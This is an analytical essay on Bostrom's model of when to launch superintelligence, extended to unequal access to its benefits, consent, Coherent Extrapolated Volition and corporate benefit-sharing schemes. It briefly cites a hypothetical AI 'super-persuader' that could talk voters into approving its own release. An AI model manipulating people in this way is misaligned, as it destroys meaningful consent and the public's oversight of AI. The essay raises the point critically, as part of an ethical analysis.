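The best date differs from person to person, as the example of the man in his eighties and the woman of 22 shows, and old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch. Bostrom argues that poor or miserable people should prefer it too, because they have less to lose (in his formula, their q₀ is low) and more to gain from a transformed world. Suppose success would add 20 years and give everyone the same quality of life, twice as good as that of a comfortable person today. The threshold would be 67 per cent for the comfortable person and 83 per cent for someone whose present life was half as good.

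These claims are about people's interests, which may be quite different from their opinions. A poor farmer might think AI is much more dangerous than Bostrom does, or care more about his religion than about living for centuries. Family ties can also change when people want advanced AI to arrive, though Bostrom thinks the wishes of old and young relatives roughly cancel out.

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the interests of the sick and the poor. Bostrom concludes that this probably makes the best date earlier than it would be if everybody's gains counted equally. His conclusion is awkward for lifeboat critics, who often appeal to the interests of the worst off.

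Part of this argument, however, seems wrong for at least some countries. Bostrom acknowledges that poor countries have younger populations, but says this only narrows the gap in remaining years between them and rich countries, without closing or reversing it. The median age in Japan is about 49, and people that age can expect another 35 to 40 years. The median age in Nigeria is about 18, and people that age can expect well over 40. A typical Nigerian may therefore have a reason to want speed because she is poor, but not because she has fewer years left than a typical person in Japan.

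### Four ways of counting a lifespan

A prioritarian also has to decide how the length of a person's life affects how badly off she is. Bostrom compares four answers, one of which is to count the years she has left. On that measure an 80-year-old is worse off than a 30-year-old, so her interests get extra weight and the best date moves closer.

Another is to count the years a person has already had. This makes the 30-year-old worse off and favours a later date, but Bostrom thinks it is a mistake. He imagines a child of 10 and a young man of 20 with the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to say that the child has the stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years so far.

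Counting a person's total lifespan avoids this problem, since both patients would live to 30 without the treatment and to 50 with it. Bostrom expects that in rich countries, people now aged about 80 will have the shortest total lives. People much older than that have already passed that age, and younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. Since far more people are younger than 80 than older, this measure gives less weight to the young overall and favours an earlier date. He leaves the result for poor countries open, because many children there die very young.

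The total count would divide people much more sharply if scientists were likely to conquer ageing without AGI in, say, 30 years. People who survived until then might live for centuries, and everyone who died sooner would count as very badly off. The interests of people with less than 30 years left would therefore get much more weight, which would favour an even earlier launch.

Bostrom calls the last answer the "full cup". On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little, as if a person were a cup that could hold only so much life. This favours a considerably later date, because the long lives that superintelligence promises would lose much of their value, though a better quality of life would still count. Young people would have much to lose from an early catastrophe and old people little. The view is less flexible than the "fair innings" that Harris discussed,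 because a fair innings might rise to 500 years if that became normal, whereas the cup would stay the same size.

Bostrom rejects the idea that life becomes a full cup in old age because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which hospital patients aged 80 and over said how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would make decisions on their behalf underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less. This is good evidence that life does not lose its value at 70, but little evidence of how people would value their 900th year.

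The paper covers how the launch date affects different people but leaves out who would receive the gains. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that the people who launched AGI might win unusual profits and glory, but he treats both matters as outside the paper's scope. His calculations therefore give everyone who survives the launch the same long life, which assumes a 100 per cent probability of access. The lifeboat critics dispute that assumption.

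### Does the person-affecting view decide the answer?

Many readers objected that Bostrom had predetermined his result by counting only people alive today. If everyone became infertile but lived out a happy life, his model would show no loss, although most people would call it a catastrophe. The model also leaves out much of what living people want, since someone may care more about having grandchildren than about living to 200. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

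Bostrom replied in an online discussion that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, all things considered. He thinks that it may be one part of a better view, like one party in a parliament, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. He also argues that governments act as if they cared more about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on services for today's population than on storing nuclear waste safely for future generations.

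That is a fair defence of studying the view, but his comparison with surgery is stronger than his assumptions allow. He calls it the appropriate analogy without adding each time that it applies only if we ignore future generations. The results also change a lot if people care even modestly about whether humanity survives. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, with no discounting. A delay of eight months gives people the longest expected lives and leaves a risk of about 19 per cent. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait nearly 11 years and cut the risk to about 6 per cent.

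### Longer life without AGI

If people could live much longer without AGI, they would have less reason to gamble on it. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend ordinary medical research, such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines, helped by narrow AI tools that pose no threat to humanity. They think this probably gives sick and dying people a better chance than building a superintelligence, which they expect would kill those people.

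Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could make the best launch date much later. If we became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, developers might reasonably wait 50 years. People would face today's risk of death for five years and about a tenth of it for the other 45, which is roughly equivalent to nine and a half years at today's risk. A much smaller advance could change an old person's interests. If a drug cut the yearly risk of the man in his eighties from 6 to 2 per cent, waiting a year would give him a slightly better chance than launching at once.

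But Bostrom's main results depend on how likely such a treatment is, which he does not estimate. Suppose medicine without AGI has a 20 per cent chance of giving people 1,400 more years, and that otherwise they have 40. Their expected remaining life without superintelligence is then 312 years, and the go/no-go threshold falls from 97 to 78 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, the threshold falls to 49 per cent. These chances are generous, given that even Retro aims for only ten extra healthy years. Ten more years alone would lower the threshold by less than one percentage point.

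In discussion, Bostrom has defended his pessimism about the alternatives to AGI by saying that longevity research has been slow so far and that an expensive treatment would do little to lower the world's death rate. He is probably right about the effect of price, but a treatment invented by a superintelligence could be expensive too, and he leaves that possibility out when he calculates what AGI would bring.

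### Brain preservation

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest preserving people's brains after their hearts stop. They argue that an AI capable of making people immortal could almost certainly restore someone from a well-preserved brain. They consider it villainous to be willing to risk every life on Earth for a small chance of personal immortality, but they offer the same advice to anyone who is. They think such a person would have better odds with brain preservation and would endanger nobody else.

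If preservation works, a person who dies during a delay may still benefit from a later launch. Waiting a year would be better for the man in his eighties if he had at least about a 60 per cent chance of revival. Nobody knows whether the real chance is anywhere near that high, because nobody has revived a preserved brain.

Bostrom, who is a customer of Alcor, has replied that existing methods may already be good enough. He thinks the main obstacle is that hardly anybody signs up, partly because people do not want to be cut off from everyone they know. He agrees that better preservation would be a reason to delay AGI. Preservation gives a selfish developer a good alternative to rushing AGI, since he can afford it and needs only to save himself. It does much less for the 170,000 people who die every day, because it commonly costs tens of thousands of dollars and most of them live in countries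 where nobody offers it.

Bostrom disagrees most with Yudkowsky and Soares about the size of the risk. If a launch today had a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, it would give each person only 14 expected years of life, so Bostrom's rule would count against it. But if research cut that risk by a tenth each year, his formula would favour launching after about 16 years, when the risk would be about 19 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that the risk will fall much more slowly, or that 19 per cent is still too dangerous for a reason his model leaves out.

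## When everyone bears the risk and only some gain

Bostrom calculates that launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the risk of death is below about 97 per cent, but he assumes that every survivor gets the new medicine. A garment worker in Bangladesh might survive the launch and never get it. She would then have faced the same danger as the AI company's shareholders without gaining any extra years of life.

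### Adding access to the rule

Let p be her access probability. With the treatment she lives 1,400 more years, and without it she keeps the 40 she would have had anyway. After a successful launch she can expect 1,400p + 40(1 − p) years, which simplifies to 40 + 1,360p. If x is again the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises her life expectancy when (1 − x)(40 + 1,360p) is more than 40. Her risk threshold is therefore:

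1 − 40/(40 + 1,360p)

This formula extends Bostrom's model and is not one of his results. The table shows the formula's thresholds, then the thresholds after adding his allowance for risk aversion (the power of 0.74), and finally those for medicine that adds only 20 years.

| Access probability | Threshold if success gives 1,400 years | The same, with risk aversion | Threshold if success gives 60 years |
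|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 93% | 33% |
| 50% | 94% | 87% | 20% |
| 10% | 77% | 56% | 5% |
| 3% | 50% | 28% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 25% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the gain is 1,400 years of life, a lifeboat critic might overestimate how much poor access weakens the case for launching. A person with a 1 per cent chance of getting the treatment could still accept a 25 per cent risk, the top of Amodei's range. If the gain is 20 extra years, she would need a 22 per cent chance of access to accept a 10 per cent risk, the bottom of his range.

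The last row assumes that people without access keep exactly the lives they had. If the launch brought them cheap cancer drugs worth four more years of life, their threshold would rise from zero to 9 per cent. But if they instead lost their wages and every remaining year became a tenth worse, anyone with an access probability below about 0.3 per cent would lose on average even from a perfectly safe launch.

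### A lottery or a known few

An access probability of 3 per cent could mean that a public lottery gives the treatment to 3 per cent of the survivors, or that everyone knows in advance who the 3 per cent will be, perhaps the company's shareholders and the citizens of one rich country.

Suppose the launch has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. In both worlds, people can then expect 64.6 more years on average, compared with 40 without the launch. Under the lottery, every person has that same expectation. In the world of the known few, 240 million people can expect 1,120 years each, while the other 7.76 billion can expect 32, eight fewer than without the launch. Those others have no chance of gaining anything, so their risk threshold is zero, while the threshold for the lucky 3 per cent is 97 per cent.

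Someone who cares only about total welfare would see no difference between these worlds and would launch in both. The favoured people gain about 259 billion years of life in total, and everyone else loses about 62 billion.

The real world is probably closer to the second. The garment worker might guess that she has a 3 per cent chance, but only because she knows nothing about the treatment's price or her government's plans. There is no actual lottery, and the country she lives in may already determine whether she will benefit.

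The people who decide when to launch an advanced AI are also likely to be among those who gain from it. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept even more. Safety research could then expose people to more risk. Suppose a developer will launch at any risk below 30 per cent and is holding back a system with a risk of 40 per cent. If a new safety technique cuts the risk to 25 per cent, the developer launches, and everyone faces a 25 per cent risk that they didn't face while the system was held back.

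### Risking everyone or killing some

One critic bases an objection on Bostrom's footnote letting x stand for the expected fraction of people killed. Suppose somebody could give 3 per cent of people 1,400 more years of life by killing the other 97 per cent. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous, even if a random draw decided who lived. But the go/no-go rule treats it the same as a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, because each person has a 3 per cent chance of a very long life in both cases. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations would consider the launch worse, because the survivors of the massacre could have children and rebuild.

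He has replied that the rule shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between setting out to kill people and allowing technology to advance. A massacre would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which some egalitarians would object to even if everyone had started with the same chance.

His first reply is correct, but in giving it he concedes that a rise in life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die explains only part of our horror. It would still be monstrous for the developers to go ahead if they wanted nobody to die but knew that their system's first experiment would release a gas that kills 97 per cent of people.

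The objection is more useful at the levels of risk that developers talk about. A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll as certainly killing 800 million people, and few of us would accept that in exchange for curing ageing in everyone else. But this comparison can't show that every risk is wrong, since people accept roads although crashes kill more than a million people a year. Most of those people also use the roads, however, so road deaths are a poor precedent for a risk that benefits somebody else.

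### When priority to the poor favours delay

Whether a prioritarian should accept more risk under a lottery than when the winners are known depends on whether she judges by people's prospects or by how their lives turn out. If we apply the square-root model used earlier to the years people have left, a prioritarian who judges by prospects should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent under the lottery but only 24 per cent when the winners are known, because most people then have a bad prospect. One who judges by outcomes should accept up to about 13 per cent in both cases, since a successful launch ends with a few people living for 1,400 years and everyone else for 40. By that measure the lottery makes things no better, although many people would think it fairer.

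Bostrom's prioritarian case for speed assumes that poor people will get the medicine. In the earlier example, where success added 20 years and improved everyone's life, the threshold was 67 per cent for a comfortable person and 83 per cent for someone whose present life was half as good. Suppose the comfortable person is still certain of access, but the poorer one may be left with the life she has now. If she has a 40 per cent chance of access, her threshold falls to 67 per cent, the same as the comfortable person's. If she has a 10 per cent chance, it falls to 33 per cent, and she should be much more cautious than the comfortable person.

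A person's chance of access, p, also changes the best launch date for them. In the formula for the best delay, the yearly risk of death after a successful launch becomes 1/(40 + 1,360p), which is again an extension of the model. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Someone certain of access should want to wait about eight months. With a 10 per cent chance of access, the best wait is nearly three years, with 3 per cent about seven years, and with 1 per cent more than 13. Someone with no chance of access should want the launch never to happen.

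Giving extra weight to the poor therefore favors an earlier launch if they will share in the benefits and a later one if they probably won't. The same is true of the sick. A dying woman without access would gain nothing from an early launch, even though she has very little to lose from it.

### What each person could reject

Contractualists ask whether anyone affected by a plan could reasonably reject it. T. M. Scanlon, the best-known contractualist, holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. Contractualists compare one person's objection with another's, and usually deny that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a grave harm to one.

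If a lottery decides who benefits and the risk is 20 per cent, everyone has the same prospect, and it is better than 40 years even after allowing for risk aversion. It would be hard for anyone to reject the plan for shortening her expected life, though she might have other reasons. If everyone knows in advance who will benefit, the garment worker has a much stronger objection, because she would face a one in five chance of losing 40 years for someone else's sake.

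Vaccination shows why this knowledge matters. Parents may accept a vaccine that kills one child in a million if the disease kills far more and nobody can tell which child the vaccine will kill. If a test identified that child, no decent doctor would vaccinate her.

But a shareholder could object that he would lose 1,080 expected years if the launch were cancelled, while the garment worker would lose only eight if it went ahead. Contractualism would support him if the larger loss always took priority, which would be odd for a theory meant to protect individuals from being sacrificed. Most of us think a surgeon may not kill a woman of 80 to give her heart to a man of 20, even though he would gain many more years than she would lose. Similarly, the shareholder has no claim to a benefit he can get only by endangering the garment worker's life.

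This reply still allows some risks to bystanders, such as the risk of flying a plane over a village. A contractualist also has to consider the alternatives. If the company could include the garment worker at a modest cost to its shareholders and chose not to, she could reasonably reject the plan. It would be harder for her to reject a plan that gave her a fair chance of the treatment and reduced the risk as far as was practical. Cancelling an unfair launch would spare her a real danger, so it would not be a case of levelling down.

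### Asking people

A philosopher can work out what people could reasonably reject without speaking to any of them, but getting their actual consent requires asking them. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but this driver at least asks first. Häggström points out that Altman has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

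Individual consent works well in medicine because a patient who refuses an operation doesn't stop anyone else from having one. Nobody can opt out of a superintelligence, so if each person had a veto, one refusal would stop the project. The same rule would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent from the whole population, after elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's people and complains that the paper on timing doesn't mention consent.

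He also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. If you asked an average person what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he thinks they would find the question absurd rather than name even 1 per cent. This is a guess, though it fits Pew's finding that most Americans would not want treatments that let them live to 120. Bostrom agrees that a count of life-years leaves out some things people want, such as for the world not to end.

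A defender of speed could answer that people are confused and would want the launch if they understood what they stood to gain. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't always oppose paternalism, but he opposes a kind that offers people very long lives at a 95 per cent risk of killing them all. Where only a known few will benefit, anyone who overrode the garment worker's refusal would be doing it for somebody else's good, so the defence isn't even paternalistic.

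People would probably give very different answers if asked. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested the name "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction at which a person would let AI development continue, and put his own at 2 per cent. Unlike the threshold in the table, the Faust parameter reflects a personal judgement about everything at stake. Häggström warns against applying it to each product separately. If each new model carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

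A majority vote also has faults. If 60 per cent of people were certain of access and the rest had none, the 60 per cent could approve a launch from which the others could only lose. A vote in one country would be worse, since Bostrom is probably right that voters and governments care relatively little about people abroad. A majority might also reject a gamble that a dying minority would gladly take. The minority's claim is serious, but granting it would endanger people who want no part in the gamble.

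Advanced AI could also make consent easier to manufacture. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a hypothetical "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. It suggests that a person's agreement might then count only if she had her own qualified AI adviser. A company that used its system to campaign for the system's release could therefore win a vote without getting voters' meaningful consent.

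### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Even a superintelligence that did exactly what its makers intended could exclude most people from its benefits, if its makers wanted that. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that it should serve humanity's wishes instead. The paper begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he said but hasn't helped him.

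The proposal applies this idea to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. A strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent, so this would not be a majority vote. The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to impose it.

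Yudkowsky wanted to keep programmers from putting their own wishes first. He called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and gave several reasons:

- They could be wrong about morality. Within living memory, black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and our descendants may find some of our own habits just as shocking. A fixed list of the programmers' principles would preserve their mistakes.
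- People need a way out. If humanity would reject the arrangement on reflection, the AI should replace itself with something people prefer, or shut down.
- They should act as they would want someone else to act in their place. He imagines a man called Dennis who says that fairness means Dennis should own the world. Even a selfish person who can't put his own name in the program should want the programmer to ignore such claims.

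Such a system might well make the lifeboat unnecessary. Yudkowsky describes ageing and death as a background rule of the present world, one he would like to see changed. If it were changed, the new rule would apply to everyone, garment workers as well as shareholders.

But it would do so only if people's wishes agreed. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values do not converge as one of the idea's two main problems, along with the great difficulty of building it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, suggests that nearly all humans might agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips. But they may never agree about who should own the machines, however much they know. If the AI then did nothing, the existing owners would keep them. The proposal therefore protects people better from extinction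 than from being excluded from AI's benefits.

Paternalism is a danger here too. Yudkowsky's rule is that people who claim to act on a friend's deeper wishes must accept the friend's refusal if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because humans are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering. He thinks an AI could go further. But humans decide whether to launch the AI, so by his own rule they can't dismiss the public's refusal by claiming that a wiser public would have agreed.

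The programmers also keep some power, since they choose the procedure from which everything else follows. The proposal can't justify a dangerous launch. Arbital presents it as a goal for developers who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue complicated aims. That rules out anyone who sees a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete two days after writing it, because he had confused a starting procedure with a description of a good society. He kept the central idea but moved the rules about how much agreement the AI would need out of the starting procedure.

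### Three tests for sharing the benefits

Bostrom and colleagues take a less ambitious approach. They ask what people with very different values should want more of if superintelligence is coming, without trying to settle what justice requires. They propose three tests for the resulting distribution of wealth and power.

The first is universal benefit. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would bear her share of the risk. Fairness requires that she get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well, since nobody can compensate her if she dies. They generalize this into a Risk Compensation Principle, and warn governments against applying it so strictly that it discourages useful experiments.

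The access model gives a rough estimate of adequate compensation. If she has 40 years left and the risk is 20 per cent, she needs ten more good years after a successful launch to break even, because 0.8 × 50 is 40. A 0.74 per cent chance of the 1,400-year treatment would also be enough. In the world of the known few, a lottery for everyone else would have to offer about 57 million of the 240 million places, or about 150 million with the allowance for risk aversion. "Some share of the benefit", the phrase in their summary of the test, could mean far less than this, and a developer could claim to meet it by giving her a free chatbot.

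Their second test is "epsilon-magnanimity", a guarantee of at least a little generosity. If the economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 per cent of its output would pay every person $40,000 a year. A sufficiently rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life with 0.1 per cent of its income. Whether it gave anything would then matter much more than whether it gave 0.1 or 10 per cent.

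This is a practical aim, because the people who end up rich would have to give up very little. But it works only for things that money can quickly make plentiful, such as pills, and not for a difficult cell therapy. People who live on gifts also depend on the giver. Bostrom and colleagues partly address this by calling for power to be spread widely, as well as money. They think most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling nobody's, not even their own.

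The third test, continuity, is meant to stop wealth and power from becoming much more concentrated or changing hands at random. The garment worker has good reason to fear concentration, but she might welcome a reshuffle, since she has little to lose and might gain a fortune. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues accept that a random exchange of places would on average help people who start out poor. They reply that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons would rather reduce inequality than have a few of the poor swap places with the rich. That is true, but continuity alone would not reduce inequality, since a government could pass this test by keeping today's inequalities as they are.

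All three tests are general directions for policy, and Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete proposals to others. They do offer a reason to make commitments early. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence or where, even people who expect to do well should want some insurance against losing. This argument is already weak for the founders of the leading companies, who know they are more likely to win than a villager in Azerbaijan, and it will get weaker as the likely winners become easier to identify.

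## Promises and schemes to share the gains

Bostrom and colleagues want AI companies to commit to sharing the gains before anyone knows which of them will win. Researchers, governments and the companies themselves have suggested ways to do it. A scheme's value to the garment worker in Bangladesh depends on who pays, who receives the money, what triggers the payment, and who can go to court if it never comes.

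*Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing the profits of AI as a different aim from letting more people use AI systems, help build them or help govern them. Achieving one of these aims does not achieve the others. A cheque for $50 a year would not buy the garment worker a treatment that costs a million dollars, and a free chatbot might teach her English without replacing her wages. A company could also license a medicine cheaply to every country while keeping all its other profits and deciding alone what to build next.

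### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes the best-known scheme for companies. An AI company would promise early on to donate part of any future profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The donation rates rise with profit, as income tax rates do. The brackets are set as fractions of the world's total yearly output, so inflation alone could not trigger a payment.

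| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year and one company makes a profit of $3 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $100 billion, 1 per cent of the next $900 billion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2 trillion. That comes to $409 billion, or just under 14 per cent of its profit. Divided equally among eight billion people, this would give each person about $51. If it went only to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get about $511, almost half a year's income. The choice of recipients therefore matters as much as the rates, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave it open. They say only that whoever distributes the money should be effective, accountable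 and legitimate, and should keep AI developers comfortable enough to sign.

The promise is cheap if a company makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it succeeded, it would owe $488 billion a year, but because success is so unlikely and distant, they put the cost of the promise in 2019 at about $650 million. The drug company Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away almost two-thirds as much that year. They think American law would allow the promise because its cost is low at the outset, and courts judge a corporate gift by what the directors knew when they made it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable then and later brought him more than $5 billion.

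The same reasoning shows that the opportunity to make such a promise passes quickly. If a company had a 20 per cent chance of earning those profits and payments would begin in about ten years, the promise would cost it about $376 billion at a 10 per cent discount rate. Few boards would consider that an ordinary charitable gift. None of the leading AI companies has publicly signed a Windfall Clause.

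A company that did sign might also avoid paying. If the one in the example split into three separate companies with profits of $1 trillion each, they would owe $27 billion between them instead of $409 billion. A careful contract would add together the profits of companies with the same owners, but the company could still lower its reported profit by spending the money on training ever larger models. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about such loopholes and accounting tricks. They hope good drafting will close most of them, but concede that the clause alone cannot stop a company that deliberately breaks its word. The contract could give named charities a right to sue, but they would be suing one of the richest organisations in history.

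A signatory would also be at a disadvantage, with $409 billion a year less to spend on chips and researchers than an equally profitable rival that had not signed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds the clause to a model of companies racing to build AI, in which each may skimp on safety to get there first. If every company signs, the winner keeps less of the prize, so each has less reason to take risks to win it. But a single rival that had not signed, perhaps in another country, would still be racing for the whole prize.

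O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall. But they argue that a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and that the money can go to other countries, while most tax revenue stays in the country that collects it.

### OpenAI's cap and the shares that replaced it

OpenAI once had a stronger arrangement than a Windfall Clause. It launched as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015 and formed a profit-making arm in 2019, as SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) recounts. Its 2018 charter committed it to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that concentrated power too much. The profit-making arm capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

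In October 2025 OpenAI turned this arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits. It abolished the caps and gave all its owners ordinary shares. According to The American Bazaar, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent, and employees and other investors held 47 per cent. OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27 per cent.

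Whether the nonprofit gained or lost by this depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and that the nonprofit got nothing until they had received the full $1 trillion.

| Total that the company pays its owners | The nonprofit's part under the cap | The nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
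|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The shares are worth more to the nonprofit if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and much less if one company takes a large part of the world's income, the extreme case that worries lifeboat critics. The nonprofit has rights to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which could make up part of the difference.

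The foundation's 26 per cent stake has probably shrunk since. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares and the valuation includes it, the foundation's stake fell to about 22 per cent, which would be worth around $275 billion at the later valuation of $1.25 trillion.

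The OpenAI Foundation holds its shares for the public's benefit, but it has so far given away only a small fraction of their value. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and its grants for the year came to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 25 cents for every $1,000. American private foundations generally have to distribute 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here. The comparison is a little harsh, because the foundation had held the shares for only two months and could not easily sell them. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026 and had paid out several hundred million. It also plans to put an initial $25 billion into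 medical research and technical safeguards for AI, according to The Decoder. Open health data may help scientists everywhere, but the plan does not set the price of drugs they discover with it.

Access to AGI itself has moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI used to say that its licence to Microsoft would not cover AGI. But Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 agreement lets Microsoft keep access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including AGI models once an independent panel has verified them.

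The garment worker cannot enforce any of this, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware can, because they police charities. The Decoder reports that they had pushed for changes to OpenAI's structure. In 2024 OpenAI planned to take the business out of the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the plan after civic leaders objected and it held discussions with the two offices. The foundation therefore still appoints the company's directors, but its own directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people are supervising themselves.

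### Anthropic's trust, fund and pledges

Anthropic has shared out control more clearly than money. The trust that elects most of its board is meant to have five independent trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, while each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use their special share. thezvi expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it after that. The trustees might refuse to back a plan that would hurt the public, but no outsider can make them hand over money. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, only shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of such a company's shares, or $2 million worth if it is listed, can sue it for neglecting its public purpose.

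Shortly before its flotation, Anthropic also said it would put 5 per cent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved, according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, enough for a single payment of about $6 to each person in the world. Anthropic said about 20 per cent of its shares would go to the public good once its other commitments were included.

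The fund will be a limited-liability company within Anthropic, not a charitable foundation. This makes it easier to share gains, because such a company can pay individuals directly in ways a charity can't. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told Boston 25 News that such payments fall in a "gray area", since it may be unclear how the public benefits. Unlike a foundation, the fund doesn't have to spend 5 per cent a year, and it can disclose less. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. His complaint is hard to answer because the company hasn't yet said who will choose the recipients or when they will be paid.

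The founders' pledges to give away 80 per cent of their wealth are larger. Fortune (2026) reported them in January 2026, when Dario Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The pledges are revocable, and the record of similar promises is poor. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge promise to give away at least half their wealth, but of the first signatories who have died, only 36 per cent had kept the promise. Some early Anthropic employees reportedly moved shares into charitable funds, with the company matching their gifts three to one. These gifts are safer than pledges because a donor can't take them back.

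Anthropic has also begun to share access. Fortune (2026) reported that it pays the members of a scheme called Claude Corps and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free use of Claude. The grants come to about $4 million. The free use may be worth more to a small charity than the cash, but Anthropic decides how long it lasts. A charity that comes to depend on Claude may later have to pay for it.

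### Public wealth funds

Unlike a pledge, a government scheme can force companies to pay. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) nevertheless sets out public schemes that the company would support. One is a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and give every American citizen a stake. Altman later suggested that leading AI companies should each give 5 per cent of their shares to such a fund.

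Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that the shares would be worth about $800 billion for six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI). That is roughly $2,350 for each American. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, each would receive about $94 annually, rising to $940 if the companies became ten times as valuable. The main advantage of owning shares is that nobody has to forecast the windfall or argue about whether it has arrived.

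Hill and Menke think 5 per cent is far too little. They describe Altman's fund as one the government would gradually use up, and calculate that selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade. Social Security alone, the American public pension system, will need another $2.6 trillion by 2032. This is a demanding test, because a fund for sharing AI profits doesn't have to repair the government's finances. Their preference for a permanent fund is sounder. Norway spends only part of its fund's returns, and its investments now contribute more to the national budget than its oil does.

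Altman himself proposed a more generous scheme in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. It would tax large companies at 2.5 per cent of their market value every year, payable in shares, and tax private land at the same rate. Two years of the company tax would have collected the same fraction of shares as the single 5 per cent gift.

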